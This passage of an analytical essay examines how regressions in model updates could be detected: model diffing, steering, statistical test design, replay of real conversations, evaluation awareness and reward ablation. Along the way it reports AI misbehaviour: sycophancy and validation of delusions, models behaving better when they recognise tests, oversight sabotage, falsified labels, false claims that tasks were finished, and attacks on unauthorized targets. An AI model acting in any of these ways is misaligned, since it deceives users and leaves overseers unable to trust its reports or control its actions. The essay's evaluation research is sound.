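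Steering with this one feature changed the overall score almost as much as the training did. But it caused no factual errors, even though the training examples contained them. None of the ten features reproduced the whole pattern of bad behaviour, so the toxic persona is at best part of the explanation.

Increases in the toxic persona feature's activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. This is a little less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had chosen the feature partly by looking at some of the same misaligned models. More interestingly, when only 5% of the training examples were bad, the feature was already noticeably more active, while the misalignment score was still 0%. The feature was also more active in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored 0% on the same test.

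Other evaluations could detect at least one of these changes. The model trained to cheat also became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, which it did in 45.7% of test scenarios, compared with 22.9% for a model trained on honest solutions. With the 5% mixtures, the bad behaviour may have become more likely while remaining too rare to show up in the test. In both cases the internal measure gave a valuable early warning, but it doesn't show that evaluations couldn't have detected the misbehaviour.

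Wang and colleagues think that GPT-4o learned many characters from its pre-training text, including nasty ones, and that training on bad advice strengthened the nasty ones. This fits the quick repair with secure code described earlier. It also fits the reasoning of some o3-mini models rewarded for wrong answers, which occasionally described themselves as having a "bad boy" persona. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* shows that the bad training also weakened a good disposition. Several of the features that shrank most represented helpful assistants, and steering experiments linked them to good behaviour.

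On this account, training changed how strongly the model used features it already had. This supports only the weak form of the mechanism-change reading, because the model's internal processing changed, but bad training data, rather than a gain in capability, displaced the good disposition.

But the method was bound to favour this account, because the researchers could find only features that the autoencoder had learned from GPT-4o's pre-training data. If fine-tuning had also built something new, it would have been in the part of the activations that those features don't describe. The steering results show that old features were enough to cause much of the misbehaviour, but not that fine-tuning added nothing new. Wang and colleagues say that longer training might require other tools, such as crosscoders.

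They also call their case relatively straightforward. They already knew what the bad behaviour was, a grader could easily detect it, and the training was short and narrow. When they dropped the test questions and looked only at activations on the training data, the toxic persona feature and the three main sarcasm features were still among the top 100. But confirming that a feature causes a problem still requires someone to say what the problem is.

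### From a difference to a cause

A real update changes a model in many ways at once, so most of the features that grow will be unrelated to the regression. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) concede that the method they developed earlier with Wang could miss the most important features for this reason. They expect it to do even worse after broad training.

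Their alternative uses a single model that sometimes misbehaves and sometimes doesn't. For each feature, they estimate how much less likely a bad answer would be if the feature were at its average level. The estimate is

$$\delta_i = -(g \cdot d_i)\,\big((a - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big),$$

where $a$ is the activation, $\bar{a}$ is its average over many prompts, and $g$ measures how the answer's log-loss (which falls as the answer becomes more likely) responds to small changes in $a$. They repeat this for a good answer to the same prompt and take the difference.

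An example with invented numbers shows why this can give a different ranking. Suppose one feature is 5 units above its average but hardly affects the answer, with $g \cdot d = -0.01$. Another is only 0.5 units above its average, with $g \cdot d = -2$. Their scores are 0.05 and 1, so returning the first feature to its average would make the answer about 5% less likely, and returning the second would make it about 63% less likely. A list of the features that grew most could easily rank the first above the second.

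One of the two models the researchers studied sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. OpenAI doesn't identify this model, so it may have no connection with the April 2025 GPT-4o. The researchers collected 148 pairs of good and bad answers from it and scored the features. Many of the 100 highest-scoring features could push the model towards appropriate answers, or push a separate, well-behaved model towards undesirable validation. The new method found more such features than the old one.

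The other model had learned to give bad health advice and had become broadly misaligned. Surprisingly, the same feature ranked first for both models. It was most active on emotionally charged political writing, and steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. This is some evidence from the models' internals for the earlier suggestion that GPT-4o's flattery could have spread to other bad behaviour that users hadn't rewarded.

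A shared feature doesn't establish that the two behaviours arise in the same way when nobody is steering the model. Steering towards provocative, over-the-top writing may produce an extreme version of whatever the prompt invites. *Playing Devil's Advocate* gives another reason for caution, because it found that different vectors can reduce the same behaviour. Its experiments reduced sycophancy with vectors for general roles such as a sceptic or a judge, and the best of these had 68% of the effect of a purpose-built sycophancy vector on one model and 98% on another. The role vectors pointed in quite different directions from the purpose-built one, but the paper says that this doesn't establish separate mechanisms.

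### Comparisons of Claude models before release

Anthropic has used model diffing on models it was about to release. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports which features grew most between an early stage of post-training and the finished model. On prompts that test for sycophancy, features for factual explanation grew, and ordinary tests showed that the model became less sycophantic. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 gives a similar result. On sycophancy prompts, a feature for hedging was second on the list of those that grew, and one for expressing appreciation and empathy was eighth on the list of those that shrank.

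These results agree with the behavioural tests, which is reassuring, but they rest on short feature labels, most of which a language model wrote. Growth in a "hedging" feature could mean that a model flatters less, or that it avoids taking a position. Anthropic says the significance of some other trends in the Opus card is unclear.

The Sonnet 4.5 card also contains the finding closest to the worry behind the mechanism-change reading. Anthropic gave the model 100 scenarios that tempted it to do something wrong, and it never did. But in over 80% of them it said the situation looked like a test, and features for fake or fictional content had grown during training. When the researchers suppressed these features and related vectors, the model mentioned being tested less often, and suppressing some of them made it misbehave in up to 8% or 9% of scenarios. Suppressing ten randomly chosen features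 never caused misbehaviour, so disturbing the model's internals doesn't by itself explain the result.

So part of the model's perfect score probably came from recognizing the test. Recognizing tests is a capability, and here it made the model's disposition look better than it was. An ordinary behavioural test would have missed that. The previous version, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios with nothing suppressed, so the new version was no worse even with its test recognition impaired. This therefore isn't a case of a good disposition getting worse as capability grew. The new version may just have improved much less than the raw scores suggest. The issue remains with Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic's 2026 system card says that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use, though so far with only modest effects on behaviour.

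Another technique in the Sonnet 4.5 card compares the probabilities that two versions give to each possible next token, without interpreting any features. It exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{old}}),$$

where $\ell$ is a token's logit, the score that a model converts into a probability. Suppose that a blunt opening word used to be a thousandth as likely as a polite one, and an update makes it a hundredth as likely. With $\alpha = 1$, the amplified model makes it a tenth as likely, so a tester would soon come across it.

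Anthropic amplified the differences between Sonnet 4.5 and the older Sonnet 4 and got a noticeably blunter model, which sometimes told mistaken users that they needed a "reality check". The company thought its efforts against sycophancy might lead to rudeness if taken too far. A feature for blunt speech also grew substantially during Opus 4.5's training. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more likely to be a "wet blanket", meaning excessively discouraging or dismissive. Anthropic doesn't connect these observations, and it released several models between them. But a developer could use model diffing in roughly this way, to identify behaviours to test for before users complain about them.

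The same technique might well have exposed GPT-4o's flattery. It compares a new model with the one it will replace, and it needs only the two models and some prompts. Most of Anthropic's feature comparisons were between two training stages of a single model, which is less useful for explaining why a new release is worse than the last one.

### What an internal comparison of GPT-4o could decide

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a before-and-after comparison of model internals for the April 2025 GPT-4o update, or for any of the GPT-4 Turbo versions that users called lazy. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) mention the GPT-4o update only as a case that model diffing could "hypothetically" have flagged. Wang and colleagues published their GPT-4o features less than two months after the rollback, so OpenAI had much of what it needed to make the comparison for GPT-4o.

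Suppose OpenAI compared the April version with the one it replaced and found the same flattery-related features in both, but more active in the April version. If turning them down made the April version frank again, the update had mostly reweighted existing features. We should expect this if OpenAI had rewarded approval too heavily. This result wouldn't rule out bad generalization, though, because models trained on bad advice also reuse old features and still misbehave far outside the subject they were trained on. To check for that, OpenAI would have to see whether the features were also more active in conversations unlike those in which users had rewarded flattery. The comparison should also include an even older version, because the replaced one was reportedly sycophantic too.

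If the mechanism had changed, the older version might agree with a user because its features represented the user's claim as true, while the newer one agreed because the user believed it. The two would give identical answers whenever the user was right. To show such a change, researchers would have to trace how features affect one another as the model produces an answer, which is much harder than identifying which features grew. Wang and colleagues hadn't done this even for their simpler case.

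The strong form also requires the bad behavior to be linked to the capability gains. OpenAI could suppress whichever features made the April version flatter people, then rerun its mathematics and coding tests. If the technical improvements survived, they didn't depend on the flattery, but if they disappeared, the strong form would gain some support, provided that suppressing randomly chosen features did no similar damage. OpenAI could also find what made the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo omit code, remove that cause, and check whether the model lost any skill it had gained since November.

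Any such result would depend on imperfect tools. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists several known faults of sparse autoencoders. For example, an autoencoder can split one concept across several features, and retraining it with another random seed can produce different features. Different measures of the same change can also give conflicting results. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, reports that a model's activations before and after fine-tuning were almost parallel, which suggests that little had changed, but that the features in them diverged significantly. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that existing crosscoders aren't sensitive enough to recover the subtle changes that narrow fine-tuning makes. So if OpenAI looked for a new mechanism in GPT-4o and found none, that would be fairly weak evidence that none exists.

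Outsiders can't run these comparisons because OpenAI has kept the weights of GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo private. They can instead ask another language model to read the outputs of two versions and describe how they differ. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that this method can compete with methods based on sparse autoencoders at revealing unexpected differences in behaviour. However, the method can't identify a mechanism, and it requires access to both versions. OpenAI withdrew the April version of GPT-4o within days, so only the company could now make either kind of comparison.

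## Tests of evaluations: whether the regressions could have been caught

A good enough test of GPT-4o's answers would have been sufficient to stop the April 2025 update, though looking inside the model might explain how it changed. Checks before release can fail in four ways: the developer may not test for the behaviour, may test too few cases to notice it, or may see a warning and release the model anyway, or the model may behave better in tests than it does with users. Only the last comes close to the mechanism-change reading, in which evaluations cannot detect the change. In the other three cases, a better test or a different decision would have been enough to stop the update.

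### Behaviour that nobody tested for

OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy in April 2025, although it says its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. Tests that developers have run since then give some idea of whether such a test would have worked.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives more detail on the targeted tests that Yudkowsky and Soares cited. On a fixed set of messages resembling real use, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy (lower is better), GPT-5's fast chat model 0.052, and its reasoning model 0.040. In a random sample of replies to real users from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common with the new chat model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paid users.

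However, OpenAI compared GPT-5 with the most recent GPT-4o, not the version it had withdrawn. Nobody appears to have published a sycophancy score for the withdrawn version. OpenAI said the April update had made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, so a test like this would very probably have detected the change.

However, OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. If the scorer misses subtle flattery, training could make the model's flattery subtler, and the test would show an improvement. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises this worry, much as Steven Adler had. The post says subtler flattery would be a large improvement in the short term but more dangerous in the long run if users stop noticing it. The measurements on real traffic don't settle this, because OpenAI doesn't say whether it used a different scorer for them.

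Anthropic tested OpenAI's public models in June and early July 2025, and OpenAI tested Anthropic's. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how a version of Claude played the user in long, unusual conversations and another Claude model scored the results. It concludes that every model except OpenAI's o3 struggled to some degree with sycophancy. o3 sometimes failed too, as when its system prompt stressed empathy and it validated a simulated cancer patient's increasingly implausible belief that an oncologist was poisoning them.

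The models usually questioned delusional beliefs at first and suggested that the simulated user seek help. After the user ignored this advice for a few turns, the models became encouraging. A test that scored only the first reply would have missed this change, even if the model had not detected the test.

We can't tell from these results how the withdrawn GPT-4o would have done either. Anthropic tested the models through OpenAI's API, after the rollback and without ChatGPT's own instructions. The scores also depended on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts, so Bowman and colleagues say the absolute values are not meaningful. The worst forms of sycophancy were especially common in GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, so the problem wasn't limited to GPT-4o.

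OpenAI has since expanded its tests for the behaviour that caused problems in 2025. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test set for emotional reliance and compared the August and October 2025 versions of ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at release in September 2026, with simulated users who responded to what the model said, and scored each of the model's replies instead of only the last. This should better detect a model that gradually gives in to the user.

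Whether a test catches a regression can also depend on the model's reasoning setting. In Kaplan's experiment, the model gave bad medical advice only when he switched its reasoning off. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, a safety report on a model already in ChatGPT, says the company ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings because most people use those.

But developers mostly added these tests after something had gone wrong. A list based on past failures would have had no entry for goblins.

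### Too few cases

A test for the right behaviour can still miss a regression if it has too few prompts. Suppose the old model flatters users in 2% of cases and the new one in 4%. The usual comparison divides this difference by the amount that chance would typically produce:

$$z = \frac{p_2 - p_1}{\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})/n}}.$$

$p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates, $\bar{p}$ is their average, and $n$ is the number of prompts given to each model. By convention, a $z$ above 1.96 counts as statistically significant. With 300 prompts, $z$ is about 1.4, so a developer could dismiss a doubling of flattery as noise. With 3,000 prompts, $z$ is about 4.5, which is very hard to dismiss.

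The developer would need about 1,100 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting this rise. A company that ran 100 tests would get about five false alarms per update. If it used a stricter cutoff to avoid them, it would need about 2,700 prompts for this test.

Giving both models the same prompts can make a regression easier to detect. Out of 300 prompts, the old model would fail on 6 and the new one on 12. If the new model failed on the same 6 and 6 others, all six changes would be for the worse, and chance would produce such a one-sided result only about 3% of the time. But if the new model's 12 failures were all on prompts the old model had passed, 6 cases would get better and 12 would get worse, and $z$ would again be about 1.4. Retrained models often differ on many individual answers, so a developer can't count on the failures overlapping as they do in the first case.

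Rare behaviour is harder to find. If a model behaves well in all 1,000 tests, its true failure rate could still be about 0.3%, because

$$(1-0.003)^{1000} \approx 0.05.$$

If 500 million people each had one conversation with that model, about 1.5 million conversations could go wrong. The developer's report of a perfect test result and users' reports of many failures could both be true.

An evaluation with too few runs can miss rare misbehavior. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave the model a simulated research task and found that it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. With only 100 runs, Apollo would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, so a small test was enough to detect the problem in that model.

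Expert testers sensed GPT-4o's flattery just by talking to the model, so having too few test cases probably doesn't explain the failure to catch it. Too few cases is a better explanation for the failure to catch GPT-4 Turbo's laziness, since few of the short exercises Aider first used were long enough to provoke it. It may also explain why Anthropic missed the damage from Claude Code's length limit. If the 3% loss Anthropic later found was a fall in the success rate from, say, 70% to 67%, a reliable test would need about 3,800 tasks for each version, though running the same tasks on both could reduce that number.

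### Replaying real conversations

Developers can avoid some of the guesswork by using real conversations as tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a way to do this, which OpenAI published in June 2026. The researchers pick a random message from past ChatGPT use, keep the conversation up to that point, and have the candidate model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for new ones. After release, the researchers grade real replies in the same way to check their forecasts.

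They applied the method to four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. They say the audit would have found "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. This was the only significant new kind of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT during the period. The result is encouraging, but it concerns one fairly common behaviour, found in hindsight.

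A sample this large can also reveal much rarer failures. With about 700,000 conversations, Williams and colleagues put the limit of detection at about 0.003%. A behaviour at that rate should appear about 20 times in the sample, with about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Among 500 million single-reply conversations, a behaviour just below the limit would occur about 14,000 times, while one that never appeared in 1,000 tests could occur 1.5 million times. The calculation assumes that the audit always detects a new behaviour when there are at least ten examples, which seems optimistic.

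Among known kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's existing set of difficult prompts. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. But across all 20 categories, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better on average than assuming nothing would change. The researchers had revised these forecasts after the model's release, though before they looked at the results.

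Sycophancy isn't one of the 20 categories, but some of them resemble the complaints about GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging harmful emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Claiming to have finished a task without doing so | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
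| Asking for needless confirmation instead of finishing | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecasts were fairly good for the two behaviours closest to laziness, but much worse for the two closest to the harm people associate with GPT-4o. The method predicted a slight fall in emotional reliance, but the rate rose to about two and a half times its previous level. The method also underestimated calculator hacking by a factor of 21, even though it could supposedly have discovered this behaviour in GPT-5.1.

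Williams and colleagues think most of their largest errors came from differences between the test setup and the live product, and they expect to be able to fix those differences. Emotional reliance may also be hard to forecast from a single new reply, because it can develop over many exchanges. But in preliminary experiments, simulating more than one reply didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

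This method could have caught the April 2025 update only if OpenAI had graded for sycophancy or the audit had recognized it as a new problem. 200,000 conversations for each version would have been enough to detect even a rise in sycophancy from 1.0% to 1.1%, which would give a $z$ of about 3.1. But more conversations would not correct a grader that accepts flattery as friendliness, since it would accept it in every conversation.

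Graders also mark allowed responses as violations. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 in 2026, the model scored poorly on hateful content. OpenAI traced the score to requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow.

The method would have been less useful for catching lazy code, because the ChatGPT data left out API traffic, traffic from Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and any conversation with an attached file. The researchers separately tested replay on coding work by OpenAI employees, using another model to simulate the tools. When the simulator had the original conversation, the code from that time and records of past tool use, a judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. A developer could therefore use replay to look for unfinished code today.

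Outsiders can try a version of this test with public data. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on these conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on OpenAI's recent private data. They correctly identified which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but too unreliable to decide a release.

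For the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in service than between successive models, which is another reason to distrust impressions that a model has suddenly got worse. Changes to the system prompt and changes in what people asked may each explain part of this variation.

### Warnings that didn't stop a release

A test can detect a regression without preventing it, because the developer may release the model anyway. OpenAI overruled testers who were uneasy about GPT-4o, and Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort after its tests had shown a small loss of capability. Evaluations partly worked in both cases, so neither supports the claim that the change could not have been detected.

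Some warnings are false alarms, so releasing a model despite a warning can be reasonable. But a vague warning is a good reason to run a more specific test. In April 2025, someone could have put the testers' complaint into words and graded a few thousand replies for it.

Developers do sometimes hold back a model. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had sometimes done things it wasn't authorized to do. This is a counterexample to the idea that developers can't detect bad dispositions in highly capable models before release.

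The shelved release is only one case, and OpenAI knew what to look for. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and the company had built new tests in response. One test gave models extremely hard hacking problems along with an easier but unauthorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the unauthorized target in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while GPT-6 Astra never did. So a targeted test could reveal a serious fault in a model already in use. The shelved release doesn't show that OpenAI would have caught a fault nobody had thought of.

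### Models that recognize a test

If a model behaves well only in situations that look like tests, more tests of the same kind may not reveal its bad behavior. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. In the clearest example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in some scenarios only after Anthropic suppressed features linked to recognizing tests.

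The usual measure is how often a model's written reasoning mentions a test. The table gives some recent rates, which aren't strictly comparable because they come from different tests.

| Model | Setting | Runs that mentioned being tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Apollo Research's tests | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | Tests for scheming | 26.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Real ChatGPT conversations | 0.018% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research's tests, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
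| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research's tests, very high reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research's tests, maximum effort | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated coding work inside OpenAI | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated coding work inside OpenAI | 9.6% |

Apollo thinks that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in its tests are not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, partly because Astra mentioned being tested so often.

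The average for GPT-5.2 combines tests with very different results. A single test about sabotaging safety research made up more than half of the runs, and the model mentioned being tested in 43.7% of them. It did so in 4% or fewer of the runs in 13 of the 15 scheming tests, including 4% in "Lazy checklist". So a model may often recognize a dramatic sabotage scenario as a test but rarely recognize a test of routine work.

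However, models can recognize more tests than they mention. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from tests or real use, it correctly identified between 98.9% and 100% of those in each group of ordinary tests, but also mislabeled 5.4% of real conversations as tests. Obvious clues such as exam-style questions seemed to account for most of its success. Written reasoning may also become a less reliable sign of whether a model recognizes a test, since OpenAI found that Astra controls its reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

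A model may also recognize a test without changing what it does. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 deceived less in the kinds of scenario where it more often mentioned being tested. But within a given scenario, GPT-5 wasn't consistently more honest in the runs where it mentioned a test. Apollo therefore stopped treating the overall pattern as clear evidence that recognizing the tests made GPT-5 behave better.

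A simple calculation shows how much recognition could hide. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate $r$ in real use and never misbehaves when it recognizes a test, which happens in a share $a$ of cases. If the test is otherwise realistic, the measured rate is

$$m = r(1-a).$$

If the model recognizes half the tests and suppresses the behaviour on those, a behaviour with a true rate of 4% would appear in 2% of tests. A developer would underestimate the problem but could still find it. Recognition would hide the behaviour completely only if the model recognized every test and suppressed the behaviour each time.

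In OpenAI's simulation of coding work, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. Astra's higher rate of mentioning tests is too small to explain this difference by itself. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. (It could have recognized other tests without saying so.)

A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave worse. In simulated hacking challenges run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra sometimes attacked outside software projects to get ahead. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't say whether internet access was allowed. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, but the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected Astra's actions. If Astra attacked only because it thought nobody would be harmed, the test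 would exaggerate the danger.

None of these studies shows a model hiding sycophancy or laziness because it recognized a test. The GPT-5 results are weak evidence against such hiding. The chat model's sycophancy score was 64% lower than GPT-4o's on prepared messages, and sycophancy in real conversations was 69% to 75% less common. If GPT-5 had only learned to stop flattering people during tests, we would expect a much smaller improvement with real users.

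The replayed conversations give similar evidence about laziness. In real use, GPT-5.4 falsely claimed to have finished work slightly less often than in the simulation, and it also asked for needless confirmation less often. It encouraged emotional reliance about three times as often in real use as the simulation had predicted. This could have happened if the model behaved better when it recognized the simulation as a test, but that is unlikely, at least if GPT-5.4 resembles GPT-5.2, which classified 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests.

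## Removing the reward signal that is blamed

Tests can show that a model flatters people or leaves work unfinished, but a developer has to change the training to find out why the model learned to do so. If a reward signal caused a regression, a model trained without that signal should regress much less, or not at all.

No developer appears to have published a clean component-removal test for a bad update. Developers have instead published accounts of repairs, and some repairs provide much more evidence about the cause than others.

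### What each repair can show

The table ranks four interventions, starting with the least informative.

| Intervention | What changes | What a cure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt patch | The developer's standing instructions | The model can behave differently when told to |
| Rollback | The whole model | The fault came with the update |
| Further training without the signal | The faulty model's weights | New training can override the habit |
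| Retraining from the same start without the signal | One part of the original training | The regression depended on the signal |

An instruction not to flatter people could work on almost any model that understands it, whatever caused the flattery, so its success doesn't favour either reading. A successful rollback doesn't either. At most, a rollback is evidence against the idea that users had only begun to notice old flaws.

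Further training is more informative, but it is easy to misread. The usual penalty for moving far from the starting point now holds the model close to its faulty version. Take a choice between one good answer and one bad one. If $p$ is the share of bad answers before the further training and $p'$ is the share afterwards, the best trade-off between the reward and the penalty gives

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{-L/\beta},$$

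where $L$ is the good answer's lead under the remaining rewards and $\beta$ is again the strength of the penalty. Let the model start with 73% bad answers and let $\beta$ be 0.01. If the remaining rewards favour the good answer by 0.05, bad answers fall to about 2%. If the remaining rewards are neutral, bad answers stay at 73%. A habit can therefore survive simply because nothing left in the reward opposes it, and its survival doesn't show that the model now works in a new way.

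Retraining from the original starting point avoids this problem, but the researcher still has to decide what to do with the removed signal's weight. If user approval had 40% of the weight and the primary reward had 60%, dropping approval could leave the primary reward at 60% or raise it to 100%. For GPT-4o, a careful test would include both versions, because OpenAI blamed both a weakened primary reward and the influence of user approval. If flattery disappeared with the primary reward still at 60%, approval had probably been encouraging it. If it disappeared only at 100%, the weakening of the primary reward mattered more.

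### GPT-4o after the rollback

OpenAI's emergency repairs to GPT-4o in April 2025 were a prompt patch and a rollback, the two least informative interventions.

OpenAI had some reason not to abandon the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal entirely. It says the signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In its first post after the rollback, OpenAI said it was changing how it collected and used feedback, to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised more personalization features. These changes may have been sensible, but if flattery fell after all of them, nobody could tell which one was responsible.

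The restored version had probably also learned from user approval, though perhaps from less of it. OpenAI's first post treats thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as routine, and the company had reportedly trained on preferences between side-by-side responses before April.

There is little independent evidence of how the restored version behaved. CNN's Anna Stewart asked it whether it thought she was a god. It offered to explore the idea philosophically or metaphorically, then said there was no evidence that any human is literally a deity. Elon Musk's chatbot Grok said no much more bluntly.

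ChatGPT's answer was reasonable, though it gave a little too much weight to ways the reporter might be right. But one answer to an easy question tests very little, and we have no answer from the withdrawn version to compare it with. Fortune (2025) reports a warning that sycophantic models may answer even the same person differently when the wording changes slightly, so a fair test would need many questions, each worded in several ways.

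Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had led the company's testing for dangerous capabilities. In May 2025 he asked in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025) what a sycophancy test would have shown if OpenAI had run one, and whether the problem had gone away. Answering both questions would require giving the same prompts to the withdrawn version, the restored version and at least one older version.

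The scores OpenAI published with GPT-5 suggest that GPT-4o still flattered users a fair amount after the rollback. They came months later, so they may not be for the exact version OpenAI restored, but they fit the New York Times report that the restored version was already sycophantic.

Because the restored version still flattered users, removing the signal would succeed if it brought flattery down to that version's level. Suppose the withdrawn version flattered users in 25% of conversations, the restored one in 15% and an older one in 5%. In that case, the April update added ten percentage points. If OpenAI retrained the April model without the thumbs signal and flattery fell to 15%, the removal would have undone the whole regression. Someone who expected flattery to fall to zero might wrongly conclude that the signal explained less than half the problem. Explaining the ten-point difference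 between the older and restored versions would need a separate test that removed a different signal from an earlier training run.

It also makes the strong form of the mechanism-change reading harder to apply to the April update. That form requires the update to have displaced a good disposition, and on this evidence GPT-4o's was already rather poor. If an update did displace a good disposition, it may have been an earlier one that attracted much less attention.

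### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI came closer to a removal test with ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began to check it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for both words to be included. OpenAI found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. It didn't consider the increases especially alarming at the time.

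GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase, and this time the company found that the goblins clustered under the Nerdy personality, the sort of personalization OpenAI had promised after the GPT-4o episode. Its system prompt told the model to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" and to puncture pretension with playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Compared with all other responses, its rate of mentions per response was higher by a factor of

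$$\frac{0.667/0.025}{0.333/0.975} \approx 78.$$

OpenAI reasoned that a general internet fashion would have spread more evenly.

A prompt that asks for playfulness could explain some of this clustering even if nothing went wrong in training. OpenAI therefore used Codex to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same tasks that didn't. The Nerdy reward stood out because it scored outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

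OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it audited, but the smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with the reward favouring creatures in 16. If each dataset were a coin toss, 16 or more of 21 would favour creatures only about 1.3% of the time. However, OpenAI was looking through several signals for one that stood out. If it had checked 20 signals and all of them worked like coin tosses, the chance of at least one doing this well would be about 23%. The audit is more persuasive because the traffic data had already pointed to the same personality.

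The comparison also doesn't show whether the reward favoured the goblins themselves or the style of the answers that contained them. An answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to favour playful answers. OpenAI could test this by replacing each goblin with a duller comparison, leaving the rest of the answer unchanged and scoring it again. If the scores hardly changed, the reward had been favouring the style, and the goblins happened to accompany it.

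Mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt, but the absolute increases could be very different. For example, if goblin mentions had tripled from 78 per 10,000 answers with the prompt and from 1 per 10,000 without it, the increases would have been 156 and 2 per 10,000.

There is a simple way to get equal relative growth. If training adds the same amount $c$ to the log-odds of a rare word in every setting, its probability changes from $p$ to roughly

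$$p' \approx p\,e^{c},$$

so it grows by the same factor everywhere. Growth of this kind suggests that training made the model readier to say "goblin" in general, and didn't teach it to save goblins for nerdy conversations. But another part of training could have raised both rates together. OpenAI infers that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training, which is the likelier explanation, and a matching run without the Nerdy reward would have tested it directly.

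Reused outputs in the fine-tuning data gave the habit another way to spread. OpenAI also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

Outsiders also had some evidence. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post from the time, quotes a statement by LM Arena, which had plotted the use of creature words by successive GPT models and confirmed the trend. LM Arena said it gave the models no instruction against such words. ChatGPT's system prompt could hardly explain a pattern that appeared on another company's site.

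### Why the return in GPT-5.5 was not a failed removal

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions from GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. This product change would reduce total mentions by about 66%, with no change to the model's weights, if former Nerdy users then got goblin mentions at the ordinary rate.

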